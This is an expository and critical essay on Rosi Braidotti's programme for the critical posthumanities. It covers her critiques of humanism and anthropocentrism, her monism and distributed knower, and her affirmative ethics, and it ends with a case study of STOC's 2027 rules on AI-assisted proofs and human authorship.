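# Rosi Braidotti's programme for the critical posthumanities

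## What Braidotti means by the posthuman, and how the programme took shape

Rosi Braidotti is a philosopher and feminist theorist at Utrecht University, where she became the founding professor of women's studies in 1988 and later directed the Centre for the Humanities. Her earlier books, from *Patterns of Dissonance* (1991) to *Transpositions* (2006), draw on French philosophy, especially that of Gilles Deleuze, to rethink what it is to be a subject, meaning a being that thinks, knows and acts. Since 2013 she has argued that the humanities should give up the idea of the human being on which they were built. She calls the fields that have begun to do so while resisting the profit motive "the critical posthumanities".

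In *Posthuman, All Too Human*, her Tanner Lectures on Human Values at Yale, Braidotti (2017) starts from the question of what is human about the humanities. She says scholars in these fields were not used to asking this because they took the human for granted in order to get on with their work. A literary historian, for example, can spend a career studying character and conscience without having to define what a human is.

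Braidotti (2019) offers several explanations for the habit in *Posthuman Knowledge*. She recalls that scholars treated "Man" and "civilization" (meaning Western civilization) as plain facts, and left anthropologists and biologists to argue over what a human is. Philosophers did address the question, but they defined the human by contrast. For Descartes, a human is not an animal, inert matter or a machine running a programme. Later philosophers kept the contrast but changed what the animal stood for (death in Derrida, life in Deleuze, dehumanisation in Agamben, a list she borrows from John Mullarkey). She adds that many cultures draw no such line. In Amerindian thought, as the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro describes it, every kind of being appears to itself as human.

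In the Tanner lectures, Braidotti adds an explanation from Michel Foucault, one of her teachers in Paris, who compared "Man" to a face drawn in the sand that the waves will erase. On her reading, people could think about "Man" only as the idea began to dissolve. Until then it was an unstated assumption, so no discipline trained its students to question it.

This claim is too strong if it is meant to cover everyone. Kant counted "What is man?" among the basic questions of philosophy, and twentieth-century Germany had a school of philosophical anthropology. It is more accurate to say that most humanities disciplines could do their daily work without answering the question, and that philosophers' answers tended to take one kind of person as the model.

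The question also bears on public funding. In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti (2013) describes a meeting held by the Dutch academy of sciences at which a professor of cognitive science accused the humanities of two fatal flaws: anthropocentrism, or putting humans at the centre of everything, and "methodological nationalism", or treating the nation as the natural unit of study. The professor thought fields with such flaws should get no public money. Braidotti rejects that conclusion but accepts much of the charge. In the Tanner lectures she reports approvingly that newer fields, such as gender and postcolonial studies, have made the same two criticisms of the older disciplines.

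### Two critiques, and why she keeps them apart

Braidotti uses "humanism" to mean the tradition that takes rational "Man" as the universal measure of value and knowledge. Her emblem for it is Leonardo's Vitruvian Man, the well-proportioned male nude inside a circle and a square. In the Tanner lectures, she describes how this ideal joined physical perfection to intellectual and moral worth and, from the eighteenth century on, made reason the motor of progress and Europe the place where progress began.

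Braidotti uses "posthumanism" to mean the critique of that ideal as falsely universal. The word is easily confused with transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings by technology. She said in a 2019 interview that she personally disliked "post-human" as a concept. Apata quotes the interview in *Rosi Braidotti, ‘Posthuman Knowledge’*, a review in *Theory, Culture & Society*.

Underneath the critique lies a claim about what the word "human" does. According to the Tanner lectures it has never been a neutral label for the members of a species. It marks access to rights, privileges and visibility, and class, race, gender, age and able-bodiedness have all served to police that access. Braidotti gives two examples, both from the age that proclaimed the rights of man. Olympe de Gouges wrote a Declaration of the Rights of Woman and the Female Citizen in 1791, protesting that the universal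 ideal did nothing for women, and died under the guillotine. Toussaint L'Ouverture, a leader of the Haitian Revolution that began in the same year, tried to apply the principle of equality to the enslaved people of the colony, and the French suppressed him by force. (He died in a French prison in 1803, and Haiti declared its independence the next year.)

These cases show that people who professed universal rights withheld them from most of humanity. They do not show that the ideal was at fault, since de Gouges and Toussaint both appealed to it. Braidotti acknowledges this difficulty in *Posthuman Knowledge*, where she cites Edward Said's remark that one can criticise humanism in the name of humanism. In the 2013 book she admits that, although she leans towards anti-humanism, her ideals of social justice, academic freedom and openness to others fit well with the best humanist values. She answers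 in the Tanner lectures that the critics demanded that the Enlightenment keep its promises and also proposed other ideas of what a human is, without the man or Europe at the centre. It is still fair to ask how far those ideas leave humanism behind and how far they enlarge it.

Apata objects on historical grounds that Braidotti traces racism, colonialism, misogyny, consumerism and ecological damage to one source, Western humanism with its faith in reason, and overlooks religion and other ideologies that caused some of the same harms. He adds that people have also done much good in the name of humanity. These points weaken her broad diagnosis. They do less to weaken the claim about the word "human", which requires only that some people used the category to exclude others, whatever their other motives.

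Post-anthropocentrism is the rejection of a hierarchy of species with humans at the top. Many writers use the term interchangeably with posthumanism. Braidotti (2019), in *Transversal Posthumanities*, an essay in *Philosophy Today*, insists that the two are "discrete and separate events", with different intellectual histories and different expressions in society.

Posthumanism and post-anthropocentrism have clearly different histories. The critique of humanism runs from Nietzsche to the French philosophers of the 1960s and after, and also includes the feminist, anti-racist, anticolonial and disability movements. Susen (2022), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, a sociologist's long exposition of Braidotti's work, associates posthumanism with philosophy, history and literary and cultural studies. Post-anthropocentrism draws instead on science and technology studies, earth science,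 genetics, neuroscience, robotics, primatology and the literature on animal rights.

The politics also differ. Critics of humanism have mostly been people excluded from "Man", who spoke for themselves and demanded justice. Once humans are no longer central, the interested parties include insects, plants and the planet. In *Posthuman Knowledge* Braidotti says that this requires scholars to see themselves as members of a species, not just of a culture or state, and to answer for what that species has done to the earth. Nothing in their education, she says, prepared them for either task. She recalls Freud's observation that Darwin had wounded human vanity and that people responded with denial.

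A person can hold one of these views without the other. A campaigner may want women or colonised peoples admitted to full humanity without questioning the rank of humans above animals, and Braidotti notes that even radical critics of humanism often leave that ranking unquestioned. Conversely, the biotechnology industry, as she describes it in the Tanner lectures, treats seeds, cells, animals, bacteria and human material alike as sources of profit. This is post-anthropocentric in a sense, since humans lose their special standing, but it frees nobody. The example gives her the best reason for keeping the two terms apart, because a single word for both would hide the fact that humans can lose their special standing without anyone being freed.

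### The convergence

Braidotti calls the meeting of the two critiques the posthuman convergence. In *Critical Posthuman Theory*, Braidotti and Jones say the aim is to dismantle the hierarchies among humans, such as those of gender, race and class, along with the supremacy of humans over other beings and the environment. In *Posthuman Knowledge*, Braidotti warns against merging the critiques into one or setting them against each other. She thinks pursuing either critique alone will lead to new hierarchies and exclusions.

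The post-anthropocentric view that humans must accept responsibility as a species is in tension with the posthumanist claim that there is no undifferentiated humanity to accept it. A subsistence farmer in Bangladesh and the head of an oil company belong to the same species but bear very different shares of the blame for global warming. Braidotti asks "Whose crisis is it?" in the Tanner lectures, and she keeps both ideas by saying that "we" are in this together but are not one and the same.

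Apata distrusts even this qualified "we". He sees a Western theory presented as universal, which everyone must join but which still excludes much of the global South. Braidotti's emphasis on difference and her use of indigenous thought partly answer this criticism. But in the opening chapter of *Posthuman Knowledge* she draws that thought from anthropologists, which tends to support his point.

Braidotti claims that the convergence is more than the sum of its parts, and that it is our present historical condition rather than a future dystopia. Susen points out that Braidotti uses "the posthuman" both as a marker of the times and as a theoretical figure for thinking about them. The two uses need different evidence. Anyone can check the intellectual history in journals and course lists to see whether two lines of academic criticism have met, but whether everybody now lives in a posthuman condition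 depends on facts about economies, technologies and climates.

### Cognitive capitalism and the sixth extinction

Braidotti finds those facts in two developments that are happening at once, and she calls this situation the posthuman condition. The first is cognitive capitalism, a term she takes from the economist Yann Moulier-Boutang for an economy that profits chiefly from knowledge, data and information about living matter. In the *Philosophy Today* essay she identifies it with the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", Klaus Schwab's label for the combination of technologies such as robotics, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. The second is climate change and the "Sixth Extinction", the mass loss of species that Elizabeth Kolbert described in a 2014 book of that name.

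Her illustrations are more vivid than her definitions. In the Tanner lectures Braidotti showed her audience a photograph of the greenhouses at El Ejido in Spain. They look like a station on the moon and depend on unregistered migrants, who move from site to site with the harvest. She says universities help drive this economy, and her example is the artificial meat that Maastricht University produced from stem cells in 2013.

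In the earlier book, Braidotti uses newspaper figures from 2003 to compare the European Union's subsidy for each cow, 803 US dollars, with income per head in Ethiopia, 120 dollars. The comparison is partly rhetorical, since the money goes to the farmer and doesn't improve the cow's life. But it brings the two critiques together, because it presents the animal as a factor of production and some humans as counting for less than the animal. Braidotti (2020) later read the COVID-19 pandemic in the same way in *“We” Are In This Together*. She blamed it on human interference in the lives of other species, and observed that the response had deepened everyone's dependence on the high-tech economy that she held responsible.

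Braidotti places all this in the Anthropocene, the name for a period in which human activity affects the whole planet. In a note to the Tanner lectures, she states that geologists officially adopted the term in Cape Town in August 2016, but they did not. In March 2024, the International Union of Geological Sciences approved a vote that rejected the Anthropocene as a formal epoch, while calling it an invaluable description of human impact (IUGS, 2024). The error matters little to her argument, because in the same lecture she calls the notion controversial and says that the posthuman condition is wider than the Anthropocene.

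### From *The Posthuman* to *Posthuman Knowledge*

The programme took about six years to reach its full form. In *The Posthuman* (2013), Braidotti asked what the posthuman is, where it leaves humanity, what new forms of inhumanity come with it, and how it affects the practice of the humanities. The book's four chapters cover post-humanism, post-anthropocentrism, the inhuman and, last, "Posthuman Humanities".

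In essays of 2016 and 2017, Braidotti developed that last chapter into a separate project. In *The Contested Posthumanities* (2016), a chapter in a volume she edited with Paul Gilroy, she defended a posthuman future for the humanities. In *Posthuman Critical Theory* (2016), she based the posthuman turn on the convergence of the two critiques, which had separate chapters in the 2013 book. She was still describing this convergence in very similar terms in 2019. *The Critical Posthumanities* (2017), an article in *Cultural Politics* that Braidotti herself dates to 2016, has the field's name in its title. There she described the field by the spread of interdisciplinary "studies" and by the philosophy that she thinks should underpin them.

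In *Critical Posthuman Knowledges*, Braidotti (2017) proposed monism, the view that everything consists of one matter, as the foundation of the critical posthumanities and asked what makes a posthuman knower ethically accountable. She then gave the framework its first long public statement in her Tanner lectures on 1 and 2 March 2017. The first lecture, "Memoirs of a Posthumanist", was about the posthuman subject and its ethics, and the second, "Aspirations of a Posthumanist", was about the university.

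*A Theoretical Framework for the Critical Posthumanities* (Braidotti, 2018) gives the programme its theoretical core. It appeared online in 2018 and in print in 2019, in a special issue of *Theory, Culture & Society* that Braidotti edited with Matthew Fuller. Its abstract opens almost exactly like that of *Critical Posthuman Knowledges*, but Braidotti now asks about the knower's "scientific credibility" as well as her ethical accountability. The addition matters because a programme needs to show that its claims are credible, as well as just, to earn a place among the sciences. Braidotti also promises to draw consequences for the research university.

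*Posthuman Knowledge* came out in August 2019, and the *Philosophy Today* essay, a compact account of the fields themselves, that autumn. The book deals with three areas, the subject, the production of knowledge and the academic humanities, in seven chapters:

1. "The Posthuman Condition" sets out the convergence, and the swings between excitement and exhaustion that go with it.
2. "Posthuman Subjects" gives an account of who "we" are once neither "Man" nor the species serves as the model.
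3. "Posthuman Knowledge Production" turns to how knowledge comes about in an economy that trades in it.
4. "The Critical PostHumanities" presents the new fields and what they have in common.
5. "How To Do Posthuman Thinking" is about method.
6. "On Affirmative Ethics" sets out an ethics that judges relations by whether they increase the power to act and connect.
7. "The Inexhaustible" closes the book, with a title that answers the exhaustion of the opening.

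Apata finds many of the book's concerns in Braidotti's earlier work, and thinks what is new is that Braidotti frames posthuman knowledge as a critical project that cuts across the disciplines. The order of the chapters supports this reading. Braidotti's 2013 argument ended with the humanities, but the 2019 book discusses them in the middle, after two chapters on who knows and how, and before it turns to method and ethics.

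## Who or what does the knowing

Braidotti takes up the knower before she takes up the university because she thinks the older humanities started from the wrong one, a rational human mind looking out at a world of objects. In the first Tanner lecture, Braidotti argues for a different picture. She does not number her steps, but there are four:

1. All matter is one, and it is intelligent and organises itself.
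2. This single whole includes technology.
3. So thinking does not belong to humans alone. It is spread across living matter and self-organising technical networks.
4. So the knower in research is an assemblage, a working combination of people, other living things, machines and institutions. It has a body and a location, and it is accountable.

One can accept Braidotti's conclusion without accepting her premises. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship and argued in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that the crew and its instruments together work out the ship's position, though nobody on the bridge does the whole calculation. He made this argument without a theory of matter, which Braidotti needs because she also wants to stop ranking humans above everything else.

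### One matter

Braidotti starts from monism, which she made the foundation of the critical posthumanities. Descartes had divided the world into minds, which think, and bodies, which take up space. Spinoza answered that there is a single substance, and that a mind and its body are the same thing considered in two ways. He also held that each individual thing strives to go on existing, and he called this striving *conatus*. In *Anthropos Redux*, an essay defending monism, Braidotti (2016) describes what all things share as the freedom to affect others and be affected by them.

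It follows that mind and body form a continuum, as do nature and culture. Thinking is something a body does, and thought already shapes the body. On the nature-culture continuum, Braidotti's starting point in *The Posthuman*, nobody can say where nature stops and culture begins. A tomato from the greenhouses at El Ejido is a plant, but it also depends on plastic sheeting, migrant labour and supermarket orders. Braidotti calls the life that humans and non-humans share *zoe*, and contrasts it with *bios*, the portion of life that European thought reserved for humans.

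Braidotti recalls that Hegel and the Marxists who followed him dismissed Spinoza's monism as politically ineffective and mystical. They believed that change comes from opposition, and they thought a world made of one thing had too little of it. She replies that from the 1960s Louis Althusser's circle, Deleuze and Antonio Negri went back to Spinoza to repair the faults of Marxism. Deleuze and Foucault then looked for power in particular places, including their own intellectual work, instead of in a single conflict driving world history. She also makes a moral case for monism. When philosophers define people by opposition, "different from" comes to mean "worth less than", but if differences are variations within a common matter, neither side has to be inferior.

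This shows that a monist can have a politics, but not that monism is true, and Braidotti herself says that its essential advantage lies in its political implications. The history is awkward even for that claim, because a dualist could argue for equality and a monist against it, though her reviewers do not use this against her. François Poulain de la Barre, a follower of Descartes, argued in 1673 that women are the equals of men because the mind has no sex. Spinoza, a monist, ended his unfinished *Political Treatise* by denying women a share in government, and he wrote in the *Ethics* that people may use animals as they please.

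Braidotti also wants support from science, especially from research on how living matter organises itself. In a largely admiring review, *The (European) Posthuman Predicament*, Terranova (2014) calls the move from Spinoza to molecular biology one of the most audacious and "deceptively easy" leaps in the 2013 book. She worries that it keeps philosophy subordinate to natural science by treating Spinoza's system as something that science has confirmed. Braidotti's use of this research also fits poorly with Spinoza's own view that thought is as basic as physical extension and does not arise from matter organising itself.

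The word "intelligent" is harder to justify than either, although Terranova does not press the point. Self-organisation means that a pattern arises from the interaction of parts without anyone directing them, as when a thin layer of oil heated from below forms regular cells of rising and sinking liquid. As Susen explains it, Braidotti calls living matter intelligent because it carries informational codes that interact with its surroundings. The oil does not fit this description, but a bacterium that swims towards sugar does, and one could reasonably credit the bacterium with a very low degree of intelligence. Neither can ask whether it has made a mistake, which is part of understanding a proof or a poem. In the lectures, Braidotti moves between "all matter" and "all living matter", and from self-organisation to the capacity to produce knowledge, but her evidence covers only living things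 that respond to their surroundings.

### Technology as part of the whole

If all matter is one, machines trivially belong to the whole, since they consist of matter. Braidotti needs the stronger claim that machines share in self-organisation, and for this she turns to Félix Guattari, Deleuze's co-author.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the word "autopoiesis", or self-making, for organisms. A living cell makes the membrane and molecules that keep it going, unlike a car factory, which makes something other than itself. Guattari extended the word to machines. Braidotti adopts his "machinic autopoiesis" as the link between organic matter and technical artefacts, which she says monism needs today.

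The claim that machines are self-making is a weak point in Braidotti's argument if one looks at machines on their own. A data centre does not make its chips or repair its roof. The whole system of data centres, engineers, mines and chip factories does maintain itself, but people do much of that work. Braidotti establishes that humans live inside technology as they once lived inside nature, and that an account of how they think should include it. Neither point requires machines to be self-making.

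### Whether thinking is everywhere

Braidotti says that thinking takes place everywhere, if we don't reserve the word for a pure consciousness above the world. She says we should also count as thinking the powers of all embodied beings, which share the capacity to affect and be affected. On this definition a river thinks, because it wears away its bank and the bank changes its course. The claim that thinking is not exclusive to humans is then true by definition, so no discovery about animals or machines could be evidence for or against it.

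The same lectures also define thinking more strictly, as the task of reaching an adequate understanding of what is happening to us and as the creation of new concepts. A river does neither, but an ape or an AI model might, and one would have to look at what it can do. Braidotti's thesis is therefore either empty, on the looser definition, or a set of open questions about particular beings, on the stricter ones. She writes as if establishing the first version also settled the second. This objection concerns her definitions and would hold even if monism were true.

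Braidotti's best reply is that beings differ in degree: they share the same basic capacity, but what they are made of affects how far they can realise it. Spinoza similarly held that all things are animate in different degrees, and he tied the power of a mind to the number of things its body can do at once. Differences of degree can be enormous, like the difference in brightness between a candle and the sun. She also concedes that recognising our dependence on other species differs from treating them as collaborators in knowledge.

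But Braidotti offers no scale, and at one point in the second lecture she grants the earth and computer networks "the same role and agency" as the humans who inhabit them, while still acknowledging differences of degree. These claims are hard to reconcile, and Susen's criticism applies most directly here. He argues that if every animal, seed, cell and machine is a subject, the word refers to everything and nothing. He warns of a "vitalist relativism" that would credit all of them with the same moral agency, and thinks the remedy is to study what distinguishes humans, such as language, self-awareness, morality and reason. He admits that other beings may have some of these to some degree, so his list will not restore a sharp boundary, but it does show that Braidotti needs to specify what varies by degree.

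### A knower made of many parts

Braidotti's claim about research is more convincing than the metaphysics behind it. For example, some four thousand robotic floats drift through the oceans, sink to two thousand metres, then rise and send their readings to satellites. Technicians correct the faulty sensors, and governments fund the work. If anything knows how warm the oceans are, it is this whole arrangement, which Braidotti's word "assemblage" describes well.

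Actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour did much to develop, had already described science in this way, treating both people and instruments as actors. According to Terranova, Braidotti objects that the theory claims to be politically neutral and does not focus on subjectivity. Susen finds it far from clear why someone with Braidotti's poststructuralist background should want to keep "the subject" at all. In the Tanner lectures, Braidotti describes refugees drowning in the Mediterranean and says that such inhumanity is one reason to keep the question of the subject in view, because she wants to work out who is ethically accountable.

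It is less clear that Braidotti's knowing subject can be held accountable. When she calls a knower accountable, she mostly means that it can give an account of where it stands. A scholar, for example, should say what place and history she speaks from and what power she has there. Braidotti takes this idea from the poet Adrienne Rich's feminist "politics of location" and Donna Haraway's "situated knowledges". In the ordinary sense, an accountable person is one whom others can ask to justify a claim, correct it or repair the damage. These two kinds of accountability don't always go together. In 2006 a team of oceanographers reported that the upper ocean had cooled. The following year they traced the apparent cooling largely to faulty floats and to older probes, and published a correction. The floats were part of the knower, but only the oceanographers could answer for the mistake.

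When the knower is distributed, somebody is answerable for its errors only if people decide who, and Braidotti gives no rule for deciding. Susen goes further and holds that no conception of moral agency is defensible without an understanding of distinctively human faculties. He is right that whoever answers for an error must be able to follow reasons. But this doesn't mean that only beings who can follow reasons can be wronged, and much of Braidotti's concern for animals is about wrongs done to them.

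Braidotti rejects the relativist view that truth varies with the knower's location. She calls her own view "perspectivism", on which each view is partial but all are views from within one material world. A fruit picker knows how hot it gets under the plastic at El Ejido, and a satellite image shows how much land the greenhouses cover. The two are compatible, and a researcher who has both knows more. Braidotti's monism supports combining them because it guarantees that both are about the same world. Combining accounts is harder when they conflict. If the owner says that the heat is safe and the pickers say that people faint from it, somebody has to check a thermometer and the clinic's records. Braidotti says that her view differs from relativism on ethical grounds, but in this dispute the difference depends on evidence.

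Susen adds that Braidotti also makes universal claims, because she describes every posthuman subject as malleable, multiple and relational. Braidotti partly accepts this in *Anthropos Redux*, where she grants her vision of the subject a "universalistic reach" but rejects moral and cognitive universalism. The admission does little to weaken her perspectivism, which already depends on the claim that every knower has a location.

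### Affirmative ethics

Braidotti leaves so much to ethics that her programme depends heavily on what her ethics can do. In the Tanner lectures, she places the ethical core of a subject in its capacity to relate to others, rather than in its intentions. She does not think that being ethical means applying rules. Her affirmative ethics therefore centres on power, both as *potestas*, which restricts and entraps, and as *potentia*, which enables. For example, a university can exercise both over the same student by charging her for a degree and teaching her to criticise the fees.

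Braidotti replaces good and evil with affirmation and negation. Negation is a state of blockage caused by, for example, violence, betrayal, trauma or intense boredom. Ethical work means turning the pain into something that lets people act again, together with others. Parents who lose a child to factory pollution and start a campaign for clean air would be an example. Braidotti insists that this neither denies suffering nor avoids conflict.

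Susen argues that "relational ethics" is a pleonasm because all ethics concerns relations. This overlooks a substantive disagreement about how to judge acts. A follower of Kant also cares how people treat each other, but judges an act by the principle behind it, while Braidotti judges it by its effect on people's powers.

Such an ethics can condemn a harm in clear cases. Torture, for example, destroys the victim's capacity to act and to trust anyone. Braidotti adds that people who enjoy humiliating others damage their own capacity to open up to the world. Apata quotes a similar line from *Posthuman Knowledge*, that the harm you do to others is immediately reflected in harm to yourself, and calls it a restatement of the Golden Rule. The resemblance is loose, because the Golden Rule is about what you would want in the other person's place, while Braidotti predicts what cruelty will do to you.

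As a prediction, it is doubtful. An eighteenth-century sugar planter could own hundreds of people and have a wide circle of friends, correspondents and trading partners. The wrong lay in what he did to the people he enslaved, and Braidotti can say so because he crushed their powers. But she has no principle that forbids weighing his gains, and those of everyone who enjoyed cheap sugar, against the losses of the enslaved. Rights are the usual way to rule this out, but *Anthropos Redux* replaces the moral philosophy of rights with an ethics of sustainability. The closest this ethics comes to a limit is the idea of "thresholds of sustainability", which concern how much a body can take. This idea could be turned into a prohibition on pushing anyone past the threshold, but Braidotti declines to do so and says that her criteria are not moral injunctions.

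Equality among living things raises a different difficulty. Braidotti values *zoe* in itself and speaks of a *zoe*-centred egalitarianism. On a generous definition of life, the smallpox virus was part of the living web, yet hardly anyone regrets that vaccination campaigns wiped it out in nature. To approve of this, Braidotti would have to say that a child's powers count for more than a virus's. She can say so because she allows for differences of degree, but then some beings rank above others, and the question of where to draw the line returns. Neither difficulty appears in Susen's assessment or Apata's review.

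### Proofs that their authors may not understand

The mathematics of 2026 is a good test of this account of the knower. Braidotti gave her lectures in 2017 and did not apply the account to this case.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 in response to generative AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, and people can do so without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares. The program committee feared talks at which speakers could not answer basic questions about their own results. It also feared the volume of submissions. The conference had about 800 in each of the two previous years and now lists 1,665.

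Each paper therefore needs a video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

Braidotti would say that the theorem in such a paper is known by an assemblage of the model, the mathematicians whose work it learned from, the computers, the authors who set the problem, and the reviewers. This describes how the result came about better than saying that the authors know it. Knowledge spread across a group is not new to mathematics. About a hundred people contributed to the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, and probably none of them checked all of it.

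Yet "the assemblage knows" leaves out a change that mathematicians care about, which is a person coming to understand a proof. OpenAI released an AI-produced proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement from 2002 about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Aaronson reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz then studied the proof closely with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, with other specialists and with the model GPT-6 Astra. She now probably understands it as well as anyone does. The proof was already affecting people before she began, so if thinking is the capacity to affect and be affected, it is hard to say what her work added. The case favours Braidotti's more demanding definition, that thinking means reaching an adequate understanding, because her work clearly added that.

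It also supports her claim that humans are not the only ones who think, at least for some machines. A system that proves a famous conjecture, and another that helps specialists follow the proof, are far more plausible collaborators in knowledge than a river. But the evidence for this is what the systems did, not the unity of matter, which applies equally to the river.

STOC is stricter than Braidotti about accountability. Its call for papers requires all listed authors to be human and makes them fully responsible for the contents. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) sets the same condition for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which now lets authors generate text with AI if they disclose it. Both conferences allow people and machines to share the knowing, but hold the human authors accountable for the result. An author can even be responsible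 for a step she could not have checked, since half an hour of explanation will not cover every line of a long proof.

The STOC committee also suggests that every paper include a paragraph on "AI methodology", even if only to say that the authors used none. This comes close to what Braidotti means by accountability, an account of where the knowledge came from and what took part in making it. Her ethics can also explain why understanding matters, because others will struggle to build on a result that nobody can explain. It is harder for her ethics to explain what is wrong with hiding the model's part in a correct and useful proof. The proof may have increased everyone's power to act, and the deceived reader may never feel a loss. STOC requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI whether or not their silence would leave anyone worse off.

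## What makes a field posthuman and critical

Braidotti thinks some academic fields already work with the kind of knower she describes. She gives a history of these fields, three tests of whether a field is posthuman, and a distinction meant to show whether it is also critical.

### Two generations of "studies"

The history of the critical posthumanities begins in the 1970s with fields called "studies". The first generation includes women's, queer, race and postcolonial studies, along with cultural, film and media studies. Scholars in these fields started from the experience of people whom the older humanities had left out. A historian of empire, for example, might read a plantation's accounts to learn about the people listed there as property. In the second Tanner lecture, Braidotti says that such work exposed how compatible with violence reason and scientific progress had been. She adds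 that this is not an attack on science.

Braidotti helped to build one of these fields, women's studies. In *We are rooted but we flow*, Braidotti (2023) recalls that her team at Utrecht created one of the first undergraduate curricula in women's studies, and that in 1995 she became founding director of a national research school that awarded doctorates. According to the Tanner lecture, however, her teachers in Paris (Foucault, Deleuze and Irigaray) doubted that adding new fields would change who holds power in the university, and feared that it would only multiply claims of identity.

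Braidotti complains that the first generation criticised "Man" but mostly kept humans at the centre. Some of its scholars wanted a more inclusive humanism, with room for a feminist or a Black humanity. The second generation, which she dates from about 2005, includes animal, plant and extinction studies. Media studies split into software, game and algorithm studies, as scholars turned from what images represent to how code and networks process data.

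The division is untidy because the second generation in the Tanner lecture also includes human rights, migration, fashion and celebrity studies, which are about people. Braidotti grants that many of these fields still express human pain, but calls their post-anthropocentric tendencies "manifest", though such tendencies are hard to see in celebrity studies.

Braidotti does not think that adding new topics is enough to make a field posthuman and critical. A scholar can write about horses, for example, and ask only how they were useful to generals. In *Posthumánní poznání v díle Rosi Braidotti*, a Czech study of Braidotti's theory of knowledge, Sellner (2024) points out that humanists already study animals, plants and machines by existing methods, and that Braidotti wants above all to change who does the knowing.

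Braidotti also has a methodological reason. Many scholars in the first generation were social constructivists, who hold that society makes categories such as gender. Social constructivism is useful for rebutting the claim that women are naturally unfit for office, but less useful for explaining a virus. In *The Transversal (Post)Humanities in the 21st Century*, an essay from the first year of the pandemic, Braidotti places COVID-19 on the nature-culture continuum because it came out of the environment and then spread through society along existing lines of inequality.

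### Objects, methods and concepts

In the second lecture, Braidotti asks what is posthuman about the environmental and digital humanities, her two main examples, and answers under three heads.

The first test concerns objects. Environmental humanists study the planet, and digital humanists study networks and new media.

The second criterion concerns methods. Researchers should combine data, ethnography (observing people in their everyday settings), artistic experiment and theory. A study of a dying river might use oxygen readings, a season spent with fishing families, a sound artist's recordings and a theory of who owns water.

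Braidotti calls her method cartography, by which she means mapping how power shapes knowledge and the people who produce it. In the river example, a cartographer would ask who placed the sensors, who paid for them, and whose reports of dead fish nobody wrote down. The map should also show what a field is ceasing to be and what it could become. Readers can use documents to check who placed and paid for the sensors, but Braidotti gives them no way to tell whether a guess about the field's future is well founded or just hopeful.

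The third test concerns concepts. A posthuman field is "supradisciplinary", meaning its scholars judge their work by the relations it can form rather than by its loyalty to a discipline. In later texts Braidotti prefers the word "transversal", which describes what cuts across disciplines, species and institutions without a fixed hierarchy. The term comes from Guattari's work in a psychiatric clinic. Braidotti and Fuller (2019) explain in *The Posthumanities in an Era of Unexpected Consequences* that he used a grid to give staff tasks that normally belonged to another rank, so a doctor might wash the dishes.

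Susen objects that academic disciplines are still thriving, and that the "disciplinary purity" Braidotti attacks is a straw man because hardly any scholar pursues it. He is right that few people defend purity as an ideal. But he also says that audits and performance reviews are strengthening the disciplines. If so, universities are enforcing disciplinary boundaries whether or not anyone believes in them, which supports Braidotti's case.

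Braidotti's own examples raise more problems for her tests. In the *Philosophy Today* essay, she says that the environmental humanities now have ample research funding and specialised journals, and work like an established discipline. Women's studies at Utrecht likewise acquired a research school and an accredited doctorate. A field may therefore stop meeting the third test once it succeeds.

The three tests are also too easy to pass. A seed company passes them because it studies plants, combines genetic data with farm interviews and designers' work, and puts biologists and marketing staff on the same team. Braidotti would not want to call its research department a critical posthumanities centre, so the definition of "critical" has to exclude such cases.

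### Building an environmental field and a digital one

Braidotti admits in the lecture that the dominant model of both fields combines corporate and academic interests, with support from public policy. She chooses to treat the fields as the beginnings of something else, and sketches how each could develop.

Braidotti's account of the environmental humanities starts with activists from the Gaia movement (which regards the earth as one living system), anti-nuclear and peace campaigners, and ecofeminists. Their activism combines with the humanities' knowledge of novels, poems, films and games. Both then come into contact with companies' social responsibility programmes, governments' plans for a green economy, and the public's growing awareness of the Anthropocene. Braidotti calls the result the critical environmental posthumanities.

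The critical digital posthumanities start with programmers, makers and campaigners for a digital commons (software and culture that anyone may use). These groups meet the counterculture from which the internet partly grew, which has links to music and science fiction. The field forms when they all encounter corporations, state infrastructure projects and the entertainment industry. Braidotti hopes it will find ways to design technology for communities, with free access.

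Braidotti makes a good argument for including the humanities. Most people know abstractions such as "cyberspace" or "the Anthropocene" through images and stories, and humanities scholars understand how those work.

The order of the steps also matters, because activists and their allies join forces before they face the companies. But Braidotti does not say what happens then. Suppose an energy company offers to pay for an exhibition of flood maps and coastal poetry. The organisers could refuse, accept, or accept only if the company has no say over the captions. All three are encounters, but only some leave the exhibition free to criticise the company. Without terms for the encounter, the steps she describes could produce the corporate model she wants to leave behind.

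### The medical humanities

Braidotti says much less about medicine. The abstract of the *Philosophy Today* essay puts the medical humanities beside the environmental and digital ones, but the text does little more than list them, also calling them "bio-humanities", and does not develop a critical version step by step. One of her remarks could be a starting point for such a field. She says people are told they have a moral duty to manage their lifestyle and monitor their bodies, often without any mention of power or social justice. For example, a fitness watch can show a night cleaner that she sleeps badly without changing her shifts.

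In *Disability and the Medical Posthumanities*, Goodley (2023) describes a growing research community, influenced by Braidotti among others, that studies health as dependent on animals, machines and environments as well as people. Goodley, who works in disability studies, sees why disabled people might seem ideal subjects for this research, since many live with service animals, prostheses and networks of care. But he is anxious about moving beyond the human while some people are still not treated as fully human. During the pandemic, for example, the British charity Mencap received reports that people with learning disabilities had been told they would not be resuscitated if they fell ill with COVID-19.

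Goodley's example supports Braidotti's claim that the word "human" controls access to rights. It also complicates her insistence on pursuing both critiques together, because a research centre with one post to fill may have to choose between them. Goodley "unapologetically" puts the human condition first.

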